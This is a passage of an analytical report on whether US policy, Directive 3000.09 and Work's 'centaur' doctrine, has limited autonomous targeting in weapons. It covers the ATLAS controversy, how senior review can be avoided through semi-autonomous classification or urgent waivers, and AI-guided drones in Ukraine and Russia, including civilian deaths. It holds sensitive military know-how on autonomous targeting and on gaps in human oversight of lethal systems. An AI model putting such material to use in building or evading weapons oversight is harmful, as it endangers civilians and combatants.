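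"Acquire" and "identify" describe finding a target and working out what it is. "Engage" normally means attacking it. If the wording is taken literally, the Army was asking for software that sped up every step from searching for a target to firing at it, and it didn't say in that sentence at what point a person would be involved. The news site Quartz ran the story under a headline about turning tanks into "AI-powered killing machines".

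Within days, the Army began changing the notice and preparing talking points, according to Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019). In the new paragraph, which The Next Web (2019) printed, the Army said that autonomous and semi-autonomous functions remained subject to Directive 3000.09, that the notice didn't represent a change in policy, and that the Army would evaluate all uses of AI in the program.

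Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* called this a revision of the program's description. Gizmodo reported more precisely that the Army had added a note and left the original wording unchanged. Companies still had to offer a system that engaged targets three times faster. The note didn't require them to include an approval button, make the gun wait for a crew member, or give up any speed.

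The directive doesn't require "a human finger on every trigger", although BBC's *US seeks to allay fears over killer robots* reported that it does. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on the Pentagon's autonomy policy, told Defense One that any revision should make clear how autonomous the system was and how far people would be involved in using force. The added paragraph didn't make either of these clear.

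This is close to what reassurance predicts, which is new wording for the same requirement, though the Army was still collecting ideas and had no finished design to leave unchanged. The officials may also have been telling the truth when they said the policy was the same. If they had always intended the crew to fire, the original notice was badly written, and correcting it didn't require them to give anything up.

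A later description of ATLAS, published by SD Québec, fits that explanation. A sensor on top of the vehicle scans the battlefield, and software picks out possible threats. Their images appear in a column on a touchscreen, beside a view of whatever the gun is aimed at. The crew can select a threat by touch and use other controls to choose the ammunition and type of fire. Having software find possible threats and people choose among them is much like Work's idea of collaboration. If the crew also decides when to fire, the system satisfies the strict limits on choosing targets and authorizing force.

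If the Army had once planned to let the vehicle fire by itself and then changed its mind, that would be evidence of constraint. The February notice is too vague to show that it had such a plan. Tank crews already chose their targets and fired the gun, so a design that keeps them doing both needs no special explanation. The Army may also have worried about software that mistakes a civilian truck for an armored vehicle. When it had to calm the public, it cited the older directive rather than Work's stricter pledge.

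## Whether the Pentagon's weapons review stopped or slowed anything

When the Army had to calm people about ATLAS, it cited Directive 3000.09, the only binding rule close to the centaur doctrine. Robert Work made his pledge in speeches, but the directive lets senior officials refuse a weapon through a procedure called senior review. The directive predates the doctrine, so a refusal would be better evidence that the directive limited autonomy than that the doctrine did. If senior review never stopped or delayed a weapon, though, it is hard to see what enforced the doctrine's limits.

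### How a weapon comes under review

The 2023 version of the directive requires a senior review of every autonomous weapon that isn't exempt, including existing weapons that engineers modify to choose their own targets, such as a homing missile with new search software. A weapon that has already passed needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer fits. The directive doesn't define how much change that is, so it's unclear when software that engineers keep retraining needs another review.

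The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, but the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the department intends to use them. A program manager may therefore be able to avoid the review by stating that an operator will select every target. According to Just Security, some weapons in service could act autonomously and are semi-autonomous only by policy. But a commander in the field still needs specific approval to use such a weapon autonomously.

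Senior officials review a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. For the largest programs, formal development starts at "Milestone B", when the Pentagon commits to engineering a particular design. For the rest, it starts after the preliminary design review. Laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments come earlier, so they don't need senior approval. Breaking Defense reported that in early 2023 even the most advanced autonomous programs, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter and Overlord ships, were still too early in development to need review.

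Fielding means making a weapon available for real operations, regardless of how the department bought it, so a prototype that skipped the ordinary purchasing process still needs approval before a unit takes it to war.

### What the officials must see

Three officials have to approve the weapon before development, and three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The directive requires all three approvals each time, so any one official can block a weapon. The directive sets no deadline for their answer.

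| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and tactics let them exercise it |
| Failures | The design minimizes their likelihood and consequences | The safeguards exist, and someone monitors changes in data, surroundings and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
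| AI | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles | The weapon's AI and its use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

Before development, the officials also check that the weapon's method of picking targets accounts for the risk to everything else nearby. The directive calls for a risk of unintended attacks that is "acceptable" given the mission, and states that this doesn't mean never attacking. It gives no maximum error rate. Two sets of officials could apply these criteria to the same drone and reach opposite decisions.

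Some of the checks also depend on other offices. The weapon's AI must be consistent with the Pentagon's 2022 Responsible AI strategy, a plan for putting its ethical principles into practice. Congress's audit office found that 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were unfinished as of April 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and a council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

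For the same audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Responsible AI guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten projects included tools for surveillance and decision-making, and some were at an early stage, so the survey doesn't show that an autonomous weapon passed review without monitoring. It does suggest that the senior officials could have trouble getting reliable answers to some of their questions. A shortage of specialists could slow a review or make it easier to pass.

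### Exemptions and the waiver

Many weapons are exempt from review by those officials, including all purely semi-autonomous weapons and the supervised base and ship defenses that Work made an exception for, provided those defenses fire at equipment rather than people. The 2023 text widened the exemptions in two ways.

One addition covers supervised autonomous weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment. The attack doesn't have to be sudden or massed, as it does when the weapons defend a base. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". In his example, a robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near an enemy tank formation, it could fight without senior approval as long as it didn't target humans, though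 Breaking Defense noted that tanks usually have humans inside.

The other addition covers weapons that defend a base remotely over a network. Breaking Defense noted that if the network failed, such a weapon could still fire with no supervisor able to see what was happening. That is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of a supervised weapon, which requires an operator to be able to stop it.

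The directive doesn't cover mines, cyber tools or any system that isn't a weapon, and that last category now includes powerful software. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS after the June 2026 presidential memorandum, argues that software should count as a weapon system if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. For now, a program could choose targets for a whole headquarters without a senior review if the department classes it as planning software and a person orders each strike.

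The deputy secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Only the officials who conduct reviews may ask for a waiver, and the directive doesn't define urgency. A weapon that gets a waiver must still follow the directive's other rules, including those on human judgment and testing. In a war with China, when the pressure for autonomy would be greatest, nearly any new weapon could qualify as urgent and skip the review.

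Under the directive, the acquisition under secretary is also supposed to make sure that programs document why they are exempt from the review, before development and again before fielding. If they do, the department has a written record of how often the exemptions kept weapons out of the review, but it hasn't published that record.

### What happened in practice

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". By then the directive was more than six years old and had been in force throughout the Third Offset, including Work's time as deputy secretary.

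Breaking Defense gave two possible explanations. Either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to need a review, or the deputy secretary had waived the review for those that were. The spokesperson's wording fits both. Work had the power to grant waivers until July 2017, though there is no sign that he used it.

Since the 2023 reissue, the department has declined to discuss cases. Officials told groups campaigning against killer robots in a January 2023 briefing that they couldn't comment on specific weapons, according to Mary Wareham, the campaign's founding coordinator. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* describes repeated attempts to get an answer that year. Horowitz, who ran the office that receives requests for review, said there were always "lots of conversations" about different systems but wouldn't name one.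 In September a spokesperson refused to say whether the silence was official policy.

In one public remark about the review, an unnamed senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop at a defense technology conference in August 2023 that the department had "started that process" and that the details were classified. The expert didn't say how many weapons this involved or whether any had passed.

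The Pentagon has not publicly named a weapon that the review approved, rejected or sent back for changes. In 2019 it said that no weapon had gone through the review, and it later refused to answer, so it may well have had something to review by 2023. But the Pentagon normally keeps weapons under development secret, and would do so whether the review approved or rejected them, so the refusal doesn't show whether the review stopped or slowed anything.

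### A rule that never applied, or one that scared people off

Up to 2019, the review itself stopped no weapons, because none had been required to go through it. Critics of the directive would add that it was never meant to stop any. Wareham told Breaking Defense that the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint" and that it helps the United States develop autonomous weapons, provided that developers follow legal and ethical rules.

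The rule could still have had an effect earlier, by discouraging people from proposing autonomous weapons. In 2022 Gregory Allen of CSIS described officials who misread the directive as a ban. People don't request a review of a weapon they believe is forbidden, so the misreading would leave no requests on record, just as a lack of interest would. Officials who understood the rule had another reason not to request a review. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the 2012 text required one without explaining how to start it or whom to ask.

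The 2023 reissue was partly a response to these problems. It expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart of the decisions and a working group that tells program managers whether they need a review. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought it was "meant to give a green light" to managers, who would now know what they had to prove. Horowitz stressed that the directive bans no particular weapon. He attributed the timing to a requirement that the department reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. In 2025 he was still complaining about people who misread the directive as requiring a human in the loop.

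If confusion about the directive had been holding programs back, some should have come forward once the text was clearer. The anonymous remark of August 2023, made seven months after the Pentagon reissued the directive, fits this. But it is only one remark, and by then the war in Ukraine and better software had given the armed services other reasons to want autonomy. Nobody has publicly identified a weapon that an office dropped because it thought the directive prohibited it. Such an example would make the deterrent effect much easier to believe.

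The centaur doctrine could have contributed to the misreading. The promises Work and Carter made in 2016 are closer to the ban that officials imagined than to the directive, and an officer who had heard them could easily have assumed that the directive said the same. If so, the doctrine constrained weapons by giving people a mistaken idea of the directive. This is a guess, and Allen's account doesn't settle it, because officials could equally have picked up the idea from press coverage or from each other.

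The rule's most likely effect is smaller. A manager who wants to avoid three senior approvals can have an operator select the targets, which keeps the weapon in the semi-autonomous class. This preserves the limit on choosing targets while the policy holds. But if the software can already select targets by itself, the rule has changed how soldiers use the weapon but not its design. Removing the limit later would take a new approval or a waiver rather than years of engineering.

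### The 2026 revision

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews to keep it current with AI. The update must make the adoption of AI "deliberate" and respect the chain of command. The memorandum holds commanders responsible and calls for AI that people can monitor and correct, but it doesn't repeat the directive's requirement of appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

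The deadline passed on 3 September. By early December no revised directive had appeared publicly, so the 2023 text was still the latest available and any changes were unknown.

People who had worked on the policy didn't expect major changes. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Horowitz said that the department had already announced an update to the directive and that the memorandum contained more continuity than change. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, thought 90 days was enough time for modest changes but not for a sweeping overhaul done properly. The missed deadline could mean that Hegseth's staff chose the overhaul or that they were late with a modest update.

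Senator Ruben Gallego was more worried. In a letter, he warned about testing and human judgment and asked how the department would protect American troops, allied forces and civilians in host countries under a rapid revision, according to his office.

Other senators tried to put parts of the policy into law, where a defense secretary could not rewrite them. A Senate panel approved rules on military AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported. That would extend the directive's phrase from designing weapons to planning attacks. But the bill doesn't define that judgment, so the law would be as vague as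 the directive.

The bill's other, more concrete provisions would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to give Congress reports of incidents with such weapons and details of its safety tests. Legislators would then learn something about the weapons that the department now refuses to discuss. None of this binds the Pentagon until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it.

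Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would set legal requirements for the review of autonomous weapons. It would also establish a policy of "maximizing autonomy", so its sponsors evidently don't see the review as a way to slow autonomy. A separate Senate bill, Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, copies the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. A House subcommittee wanted controls on software that influences decisions about force, including software that develops targets or recommends attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Such software can escape the senior review because it isn't classed as a weapon.

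### Was the directive one of the "unnecessary barriers"?

Trump's memorandum ordering an update to the directive doesn't clearly show that the White House thought the directive had slowed weapons down. Gallego's office said Trump ordered the update to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but that phrase comes from the memorandum's general policy on adopting AI, next to a call to make commercial models widely available to national security staff. The order to update the directive is in a later section and requires only that the new text be consistent with the general policy. That policy also calls for controllable systems and rigorous testing, which Hegseth could cite to justify keeping the senior review.

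Even an order explicitly about the directive would only show what the president's advisers believed about it, and many officials had been wrong about the directive before. Hegseth has complained about slow procedures in general terms, calling "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable in a January 2026 speech that NPR quoted. A senior review, with three approvers and a working group, fits that description well, but Hegseth didn't name a weapon that had been waiting for one.

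Buying weapons is also slow for reasons other than the review. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Hegseth issued a memo in November 2026 to reform the lengthy approvals for counter-drone weapons. Many of these weapons would be exempt from senior review, either because they jam drones or because an operator supervises them in defense of a base. The review is therefore unlikely to explain much of the delay in approving them.

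The new directive could provide better evidence than the order did. If Hegseth abolishes the senior review and within months the services bring forward autonomous weapons whose designs were already finished, that would suggest the review had been holding them back. If program managers keep describing their weapons as semi-autonomous, the main obstacles are more likely to be unreliable software or commanders who don't want machines to choose the targets.

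## Choosing the target: AI terminal guidance in Ukraine

Neither Directive 3000.09 nor Robert Work's promises bound the Ukrainian army. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the government in Kyiv, noted in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that Ukrainian law and policy don't define an autonomous weapon. The March 2025 study draws on dozens of interviews. If Ukrainian soldiers still choose the targets themselves, the centaur doctrine is unlikely to be the reason, and the actual reason could also explain why people choose the targets for American weapons.

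### How a guided strike works

Most Ukrainian strikes near the front use first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. Their weak point is the radio link. Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out the signal within 200 to 300 meters, so the pilot often loses the connection just before impact. Hills and buildings can also block the signal.

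Terminal guidance covers that last stretch. The pilot flies to the area and searches the video for a target. With the module made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, the pilot finds a truck and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck on the screen. One algorithm then follows the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the truck's outline. The software runs on a small computer aboard the drone, so the attack continues if jamming cuts the link. Bondar explained in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* that the software typically flies the last 100 to 1,000 meters. With VGI-9, another common system, the pilot can still nudge the drone toward a weak spot while the link holds.

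The AI Incident Database includes a New York Times account of one such attack, on a warehouse in Borysivka. After piloted drones missed the building, two operators sent a Bumblebee, an American quadcopter. It lost its connection to them as it dived, but kept adjusting its heading and speed and exploded against an outside wall. It was unclear whether the blast hurt any Russian soldiers.

Nobody could have called off that attack in its last seconds. The Bumblebee still counts as semi-autonomous under the American directive, as a homing missile does, because its operators chose the building and decided to attack it before the drone lost contact.

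A weapon's class depends on what it is meant to do, so a drone that goes astray doesn't become an autonomous weapon. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage of a Russian Lancet-3 drone that locked on to an armored vehicle, swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. Its class would have been the same if it had struck an ambulance that nobody had chosen as a target.

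### How many drones it takes

Bondar estimated that guidance raises a strike's success rate from 10-20 percent to 70-80 percent and cuts the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. Her interviews included companies that sell the technology. She also defined success loosely. Ukrainian forces expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit the tank but may miss the spot where a hit would destroy it.

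The lower figure is more disputed. Operators told her that cheap FPV drones succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. In the summer of 2024, an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that hit rates for manually controlled drones in general had fallen to 30 to 50 percent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. A unit that already hits with 40 percent of its drones would less than double its success rate by reaching 75 percent.

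The price and performance figures given here for the TFL-1 module all come from its manufacturer, The Fourth Law. Bondar put the price at $50 to $100, and DroneXL (2026) at about $70. The company first claimed that the module made missions two to five times as successful, according to Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results with FPV drone final approach autonomy*. In September 2025 its chief executive told Litnarovych, a reporter for UNITED24 Media, that the gain was two to four times. By June 2026 the company claimed that the module made a drone four times more likely to hit, according to Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* (2026).

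Users have reported less consistent results. DroneXL mentions preliminary data from brigades in which the hit rate rose from 20 to 80 percent. But Ukraine's Nemesis brigade, which bought 100 modules, had a success rate of about 50 percent in its first 20 combat uses, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. The module had hit ten times out of ten in early trials. With only 20 combat uses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent.

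If each drone hits with probability *p*, a unit needs an average of 1/*p* drones per hit. To have a 90 percent chance of at least one hit, it needs enough drones that the chance of all of them missing, (1 − *p*)ⁿ for *n* drones, falls to 10 percent.

| Hit rate | Where the figure comes from | Average drones per hit | Drones for a 90 percent chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent, no guidance | Middle of Bondar's range | 6.7 | 15 |
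| 40 percent, no guidance | Middle of the Ukrainian official's range | 2.5 | 5 |
| 50 percent, guided | Nemesis brigade, a user | 2 | 4 |
| 70 percent, guided | Sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, from its maker | 1.4 | 2 |
| 75 percent, guided | Middle of Bondar's range | 1.3 | 2 |

The pamphlet, which DroneXL (2026) quoted, actually promises "over 70%" direct hits.

Suppose a drone costs $1,000 and the module adds $100. At a 15 percent hit rate, one hit costs about $6,700 in drones. With guidance, it costs about $1,500 at Bondar's rate and $2,200 at the Nemesis brigade's. A unit that started at 40 percent was paying $2,500 per hit, so it saves much less, though the module still pays for itself at either rate. The calculation assumes that each drone succeeds or fails independently, but drones without the module tend to fail together when they fly at the same jammer, so a unit that sends 15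 may lose them all more often than this calculation implies.

Of the nearly 2 million drones that Kyiv ordered in 2024, Bondar could confirm AI guidance on only 10,000, though she thought the real number might be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted it on at least half of its purchases in 2025. Breaking Defense calculated that this would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", which seems far too high. With the middle values of Bondar's hit rates, 2 million unguided drones would hit 300,000 times. If half of them had guidance, they would hit 900,000 times, three times as many.

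### Why many units preferred a cable

The first wave of guided drones disappointed the soldiers who used them. Ukraine was using them on a large scale in March 2024, but interest had collapsed by June, the head of the drone company Twist Robotics says in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. He blamed a competitor that sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training. Soldiers configured the kits badly, saw the drones miss and stopped paying for upgrades.

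The complaints continued in 2025. A pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that the software handled moving targets badly, such as a vehicle on rough ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia brigade, said that it worked poorly around trees and could mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle. In one operation his team used it only after a first drone had hit, and he found it most useful when the target was already burning.

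A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years said much the same in May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War. He called the technology "raw" and said FPV cameras couldn't recognize targets 500 meters away. Russian jammers along the front line also made it hard to bring a quadcopter close enough to lock on. Guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, which fly farther. The institute concluded in June 2025 that neither side had used AI drones at scale.

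Both armies turned instead to drones controlled through a trailing fiber-optic cable, whose signal jammers cannot block. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that this simpler Russian solution had proved far more effective than AI targeting. The cable also keeps the pilot in control until impact, which is more than the American directive requires. The soldiers who chose it wanted a drone that hit its target, though the resulting weapon could look like the product of a doctrine about human control.

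### What changed in 2026

The institute's judgment about scale is now out of date. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI guidance spread among short-range FPV drones in 2025 and, in 2026, among fixed-wing drones that strike supply routes far behind the front. DroneXL reported that more than 50 Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's systems by April.

The Hornet is the best-known of the longer-range drones. It is an American loitering munition, a flying bomb that can search or wait before it attacks. The drone is made of polystyrene, has a wingspan of about two meters and costs about $6,000, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. Perennial Autonomy, formerly Swift Beat and Project Eagle, makes the Hornet. Eric Schmidt, who led the AI commission of which Work was vice chairman, founded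 the company.

Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in the three months to early September 2026, and most of those strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting, according to an unnamed defense official or insider quoted in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), a report for the military publisher Janes. If the figure is right, Ukraine used as many Hornets in those three months as the total number of AI-guided drones Bondar could confirm for 2024.

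It is less clear how many of them hit their targets. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, cites 130 analyst-assessed strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, with the number rising since January. These strikes and the number of Hornets don't yield a hit rate, because the figures cover different periods, other types of drone took part and analysts miss strikes that nobody films. In 2025, Lyuba Shipovich, whose organization trains Ukrainian drone crews, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting worked best at 40 to 120 kilometers and against fixed targets such as radars. The campaign against trucks suggests that guidance has improved since then.

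RSIS also judged that Russian jamming had failed to keep pace, since a drone with onboard guidance needs no link to its operator. Terminal guidance was attractive because it could overcome jamming, but this does not determine whether the operator still picks the target.

### Who picks the Hornet's target?

In the most detailed public account, a person approves each target. Khomenko's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO–Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics* reports that the Hornet's software identifies, classifies and ranks objects in the camera image, and that an operator connected through Starlink satellites approves one before the drone attacks. The April 2026 article relays the German newspaper BILD, which relied on footage and information attributed to Ukraine's Azov corps. RSIS likewise calls this type of drone semi-autonomous.

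Other descriptions leave out the operator. Rozouvan reported that the Janes reference book on drones credits the Hornet with "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". Trench Art's *The Tech Took Years To Get Here* (2026) describes Hornets that "autonomously hunt for Russian supply trucks" up to 100 miles behind the front.

Dmitry Kuzyakin, who runs a Russian drone design center, went further in July 2026. He told a Russian state broadcaster that the Americans had handed the choice of target entirely to program code, as Feshchuk (2026) reports in *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*. In October he told another Russian outlet that the Hornet had no "smart AI", only preset algorithms for navigation and object recognition, according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). Both statements could be true, since a crude program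 can also pick a target. But both are weak evidence, because Kuzyakin was accusing the Americans of endangering buses full of children in July and belittling an enemy weapon in October.

The Ukrainian accounts may be describing different things. A drone may be able to find and attack a truck by itself even though its unit insists on approving the truck first, as with Anduril's Altius.

The Hornet's classification depends on what it does when the link fails before anyone has approved a target. Trench Art reports that the software recognizes military targets automatically and can steer the drone to a hit after the operator loses contact. If it only finishes attacks that an operator has already approved, the Hornet is a long-range version of the drone with the red square. If it may also choose a truck itself, it is an autonomous weapon under the directive, even if people approve every strike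 while the connection works. The public descriptions are consistent with both possibilities.

Most strikes used "AI guidance and targeting", but that phrase covers both designs, so it doesn't show that software chose the targets. Rozouvan relays a Russian security source's statement that most Ukrainian drones reach their targets on preprogrammed routes. That doesn't show it either, because people who program a route to a refinery have already chosen the refinery as the target.

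### Drones that choose for themselves

There is one clear report of Ukrainian drones passing the limit. In mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, Ukrainian forces reportedly switched ten drones to a "Terminator mode" in which they found and killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight. The story became public only on 10 June 2026, in New Scientist. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the article, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the drones would destroy anything in a given area. "Everything it sees will be killed," said Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker quoted by Tom's Hardware (2026). He said there was no connection to the drone at all, not even video.

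In such an attack, a person chooses only the area and the moment. The drones exceed the strict limit on choosing targets, and the person authorizes only the attack as a whole. Work's 2021 principles might still permit the attack, because an officer knowingly starts it. But the officer would also have to know enough about the area to judge the attack lawful. With a weapon that kills everything it detects, the officer would have to be confident that the area holds no civilians, medics or soldiers trying to surrender.

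The evidence is thin. It comes from one industry figure speaking two years later, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treated the event as unconfirmed. The event was apparently a one-off test. If it took place, Bondar's March 2025 statement that full autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" was slightly too strong, though still a fair description of ordinary fighting.

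Ukrainian companies have kept working toward the same capability. According to DroneXL, Odd Systems is testing drones that fly a route alone and strike targets they match to a preloaded database, inside a fixed geographic boundary. The operator only plans the mission. ZIR System, which Bondar interviewed, sells a kit that detects targets automatically and locks on from a kilometer away. The company wants drones to search a zone and attack without any communication. Its software recognizes infantry, tanks and artillery, but also civilian cars and minivans. This could help a drone avoid civilian vehicles or let its user attack them, depending on the instructions.

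With software from the company Swarmer, a person marks the area and authorizes the attack, and a group of drones decides which of them strikes and when, according to The Decoder. In a typical mission, they attack a Russian position that a reconnaissance drone has scouted. The drones are dividing up the attack if the person has picked that position, but they may also be choosing targets if the person has marked only an area. Ukrainian forces had flown more than a hundred such missions by 2025, Euromaidan Press reported.

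Interceptors, which attack other drones, would break the doctrine's rules least. Davyd Aloian, deputy secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council, told Defense One that the country was linking its sensors and interceptors into one network. He said that "one day we will have only like 10 guys" approving interceptions, and that once approved, each interceptor would fly to its target automatically. The Fourth Law plans to go further, with sentry drones that wait in front of a trench and launch themselves when they detect an incoming FPV drone.

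Ten people approving interceptions for a whole country would have very little time for each one during a mass attack. They would still authorize the shots, but software would have found and identified the targets, and probably ranked them. The doctrine would have allowed even the sentry drones, because Work always made an exception for defense at machine speed, and an interceptor that hits a drone kills nobody unless the wreckage falls on someone.

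Russia has probably gone further than Ukraine in regular use of autonomous targeting. The Institute for the Study of War described a Russian drone that detects, classifies and selects targets, and strikes without an operator's authorization. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in May 2025, in test groups of two to six. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists similar abilities for a drone called the V2U and reports that it had attacked groups of people at markets.

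On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed Oleksii Svirin, Roman Karpii and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. According to The Insider, which summarized a New York Times investigation, Russian operators had sent the drone to that station, and its software then selected a target on the final stretch. Developers had reportedly trained the software to recognize propane tanks. The drone failed to steer around a building and never reached a tank. Bondar called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system.

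Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) applies a label that is less certain under the American definition, which depends on what the operators intended. If they meant to destroy that gas station and left only the point of impact to the software, people chose the target, but if they let the drone attack any propane tank it found nearby, the software did. The people killed weren't the target in either case, and investigators can't determine the operators' intent from the wreckage.

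### What Ukraine can show about an American doctrine

Ukraine is a rough comparison case for whether the doctrine limited autonomy. It urgently needed to hit targets and had neither the Pentagon's directive nor an official like Robert Work promoting the doctrine. Yet by early 2025 it had mostly arrived at the division of labor Work described, with people choosing targets and machines guiding weapons to them. The reported problems with puddles and forests explain much of that. An American drone could therefore leave the choice to an operator because of the limits of its software, so the operator's presence is poor evidence that the doctrine constrained autonomy.

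Software is only part of the explanation. Bondar found that Ukrainian forces wanted as much autonomy as possible but kept decisions to engage in human hands, partly for ethical reasons. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) also cited ethics as the reason people keep control of long-range strikes. Soldiers can evidently hold such views without a Pentagon doctrine. Kyiv may also have wanted to avoid alarming the countries that arm it, in which case American attitudes would have mattered indirectly.

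Another weakness of the comparison is that the Pentagon spent those years at peace with the great powers it was planning against, so it could keep scruples that Ukraine could not. Even if Ukraine had dropped every limit in 2022, the doctrine might still have restrained American program managers.

American companies stay closer to the doctrine because they hope to sell to the Pentagon as well as to Kyiv. Perennial Autonomy sent Ukraine tens of thousands of its Bumblebee V1 drones, according to *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026). A source close to the company told Rozouvan that the Bumblebee's AI identifies targets "which the human operator then chooses from". The source said the drone was "intentionally built to not be fully autonomous" because the company doesn't support machines that select or engage targets entirely on their own.

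This is better evidence of a deliberate limit than anything the Army wrote about ATLAS, because the company says it designed the weapon around that limit. But this is the company's own account, and the company attributes the decision to its principles without mentioning the directive or a customer's requirement. Its position is also more cautious than that of Schmidt's commission, which opposed a ban on autonomous weapons in 2021. The company could have chosen the same design to avoid senior review or to look responsible.

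On 30 January 2026, the Pentagon's Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which works on defenses against drones, awarded the company an agreement for a second version of the Bumblebee. The Army had been assessing the first version for reconnaissance and for chasing hostile drones. Under the doctrine, the choice of target matters less in those jobs than in an attack on people.

The Hornet would be a better test. The company demonstrated it at an American military exercise in California in July 2026, and the directive would require senior review before fielding if the Pentagon bought a version that could choose which trucks to attack. If the Pentagon asked for a version that always waits for approval, while Ukraine flew one that doesn't, the difference would be the kind of evidence that has been missing so far. It would suggest that American policy had limited autonomy, through the directive at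 least as much as through Work's speeches.

The Pentagon has also paid for kits that add guidance to ordinary drones, including under a 2025 contract with the software company Auterion. These purchases show that the department accepts software that finishes an attack after the link to the operator fails, which the doctrine never ruled out. The contract would show that the doctrine limited autonomy only if it required an operator to mark each target even though the kit could find targets on its own.

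## Directing many machines: Replicator and the programs that followed

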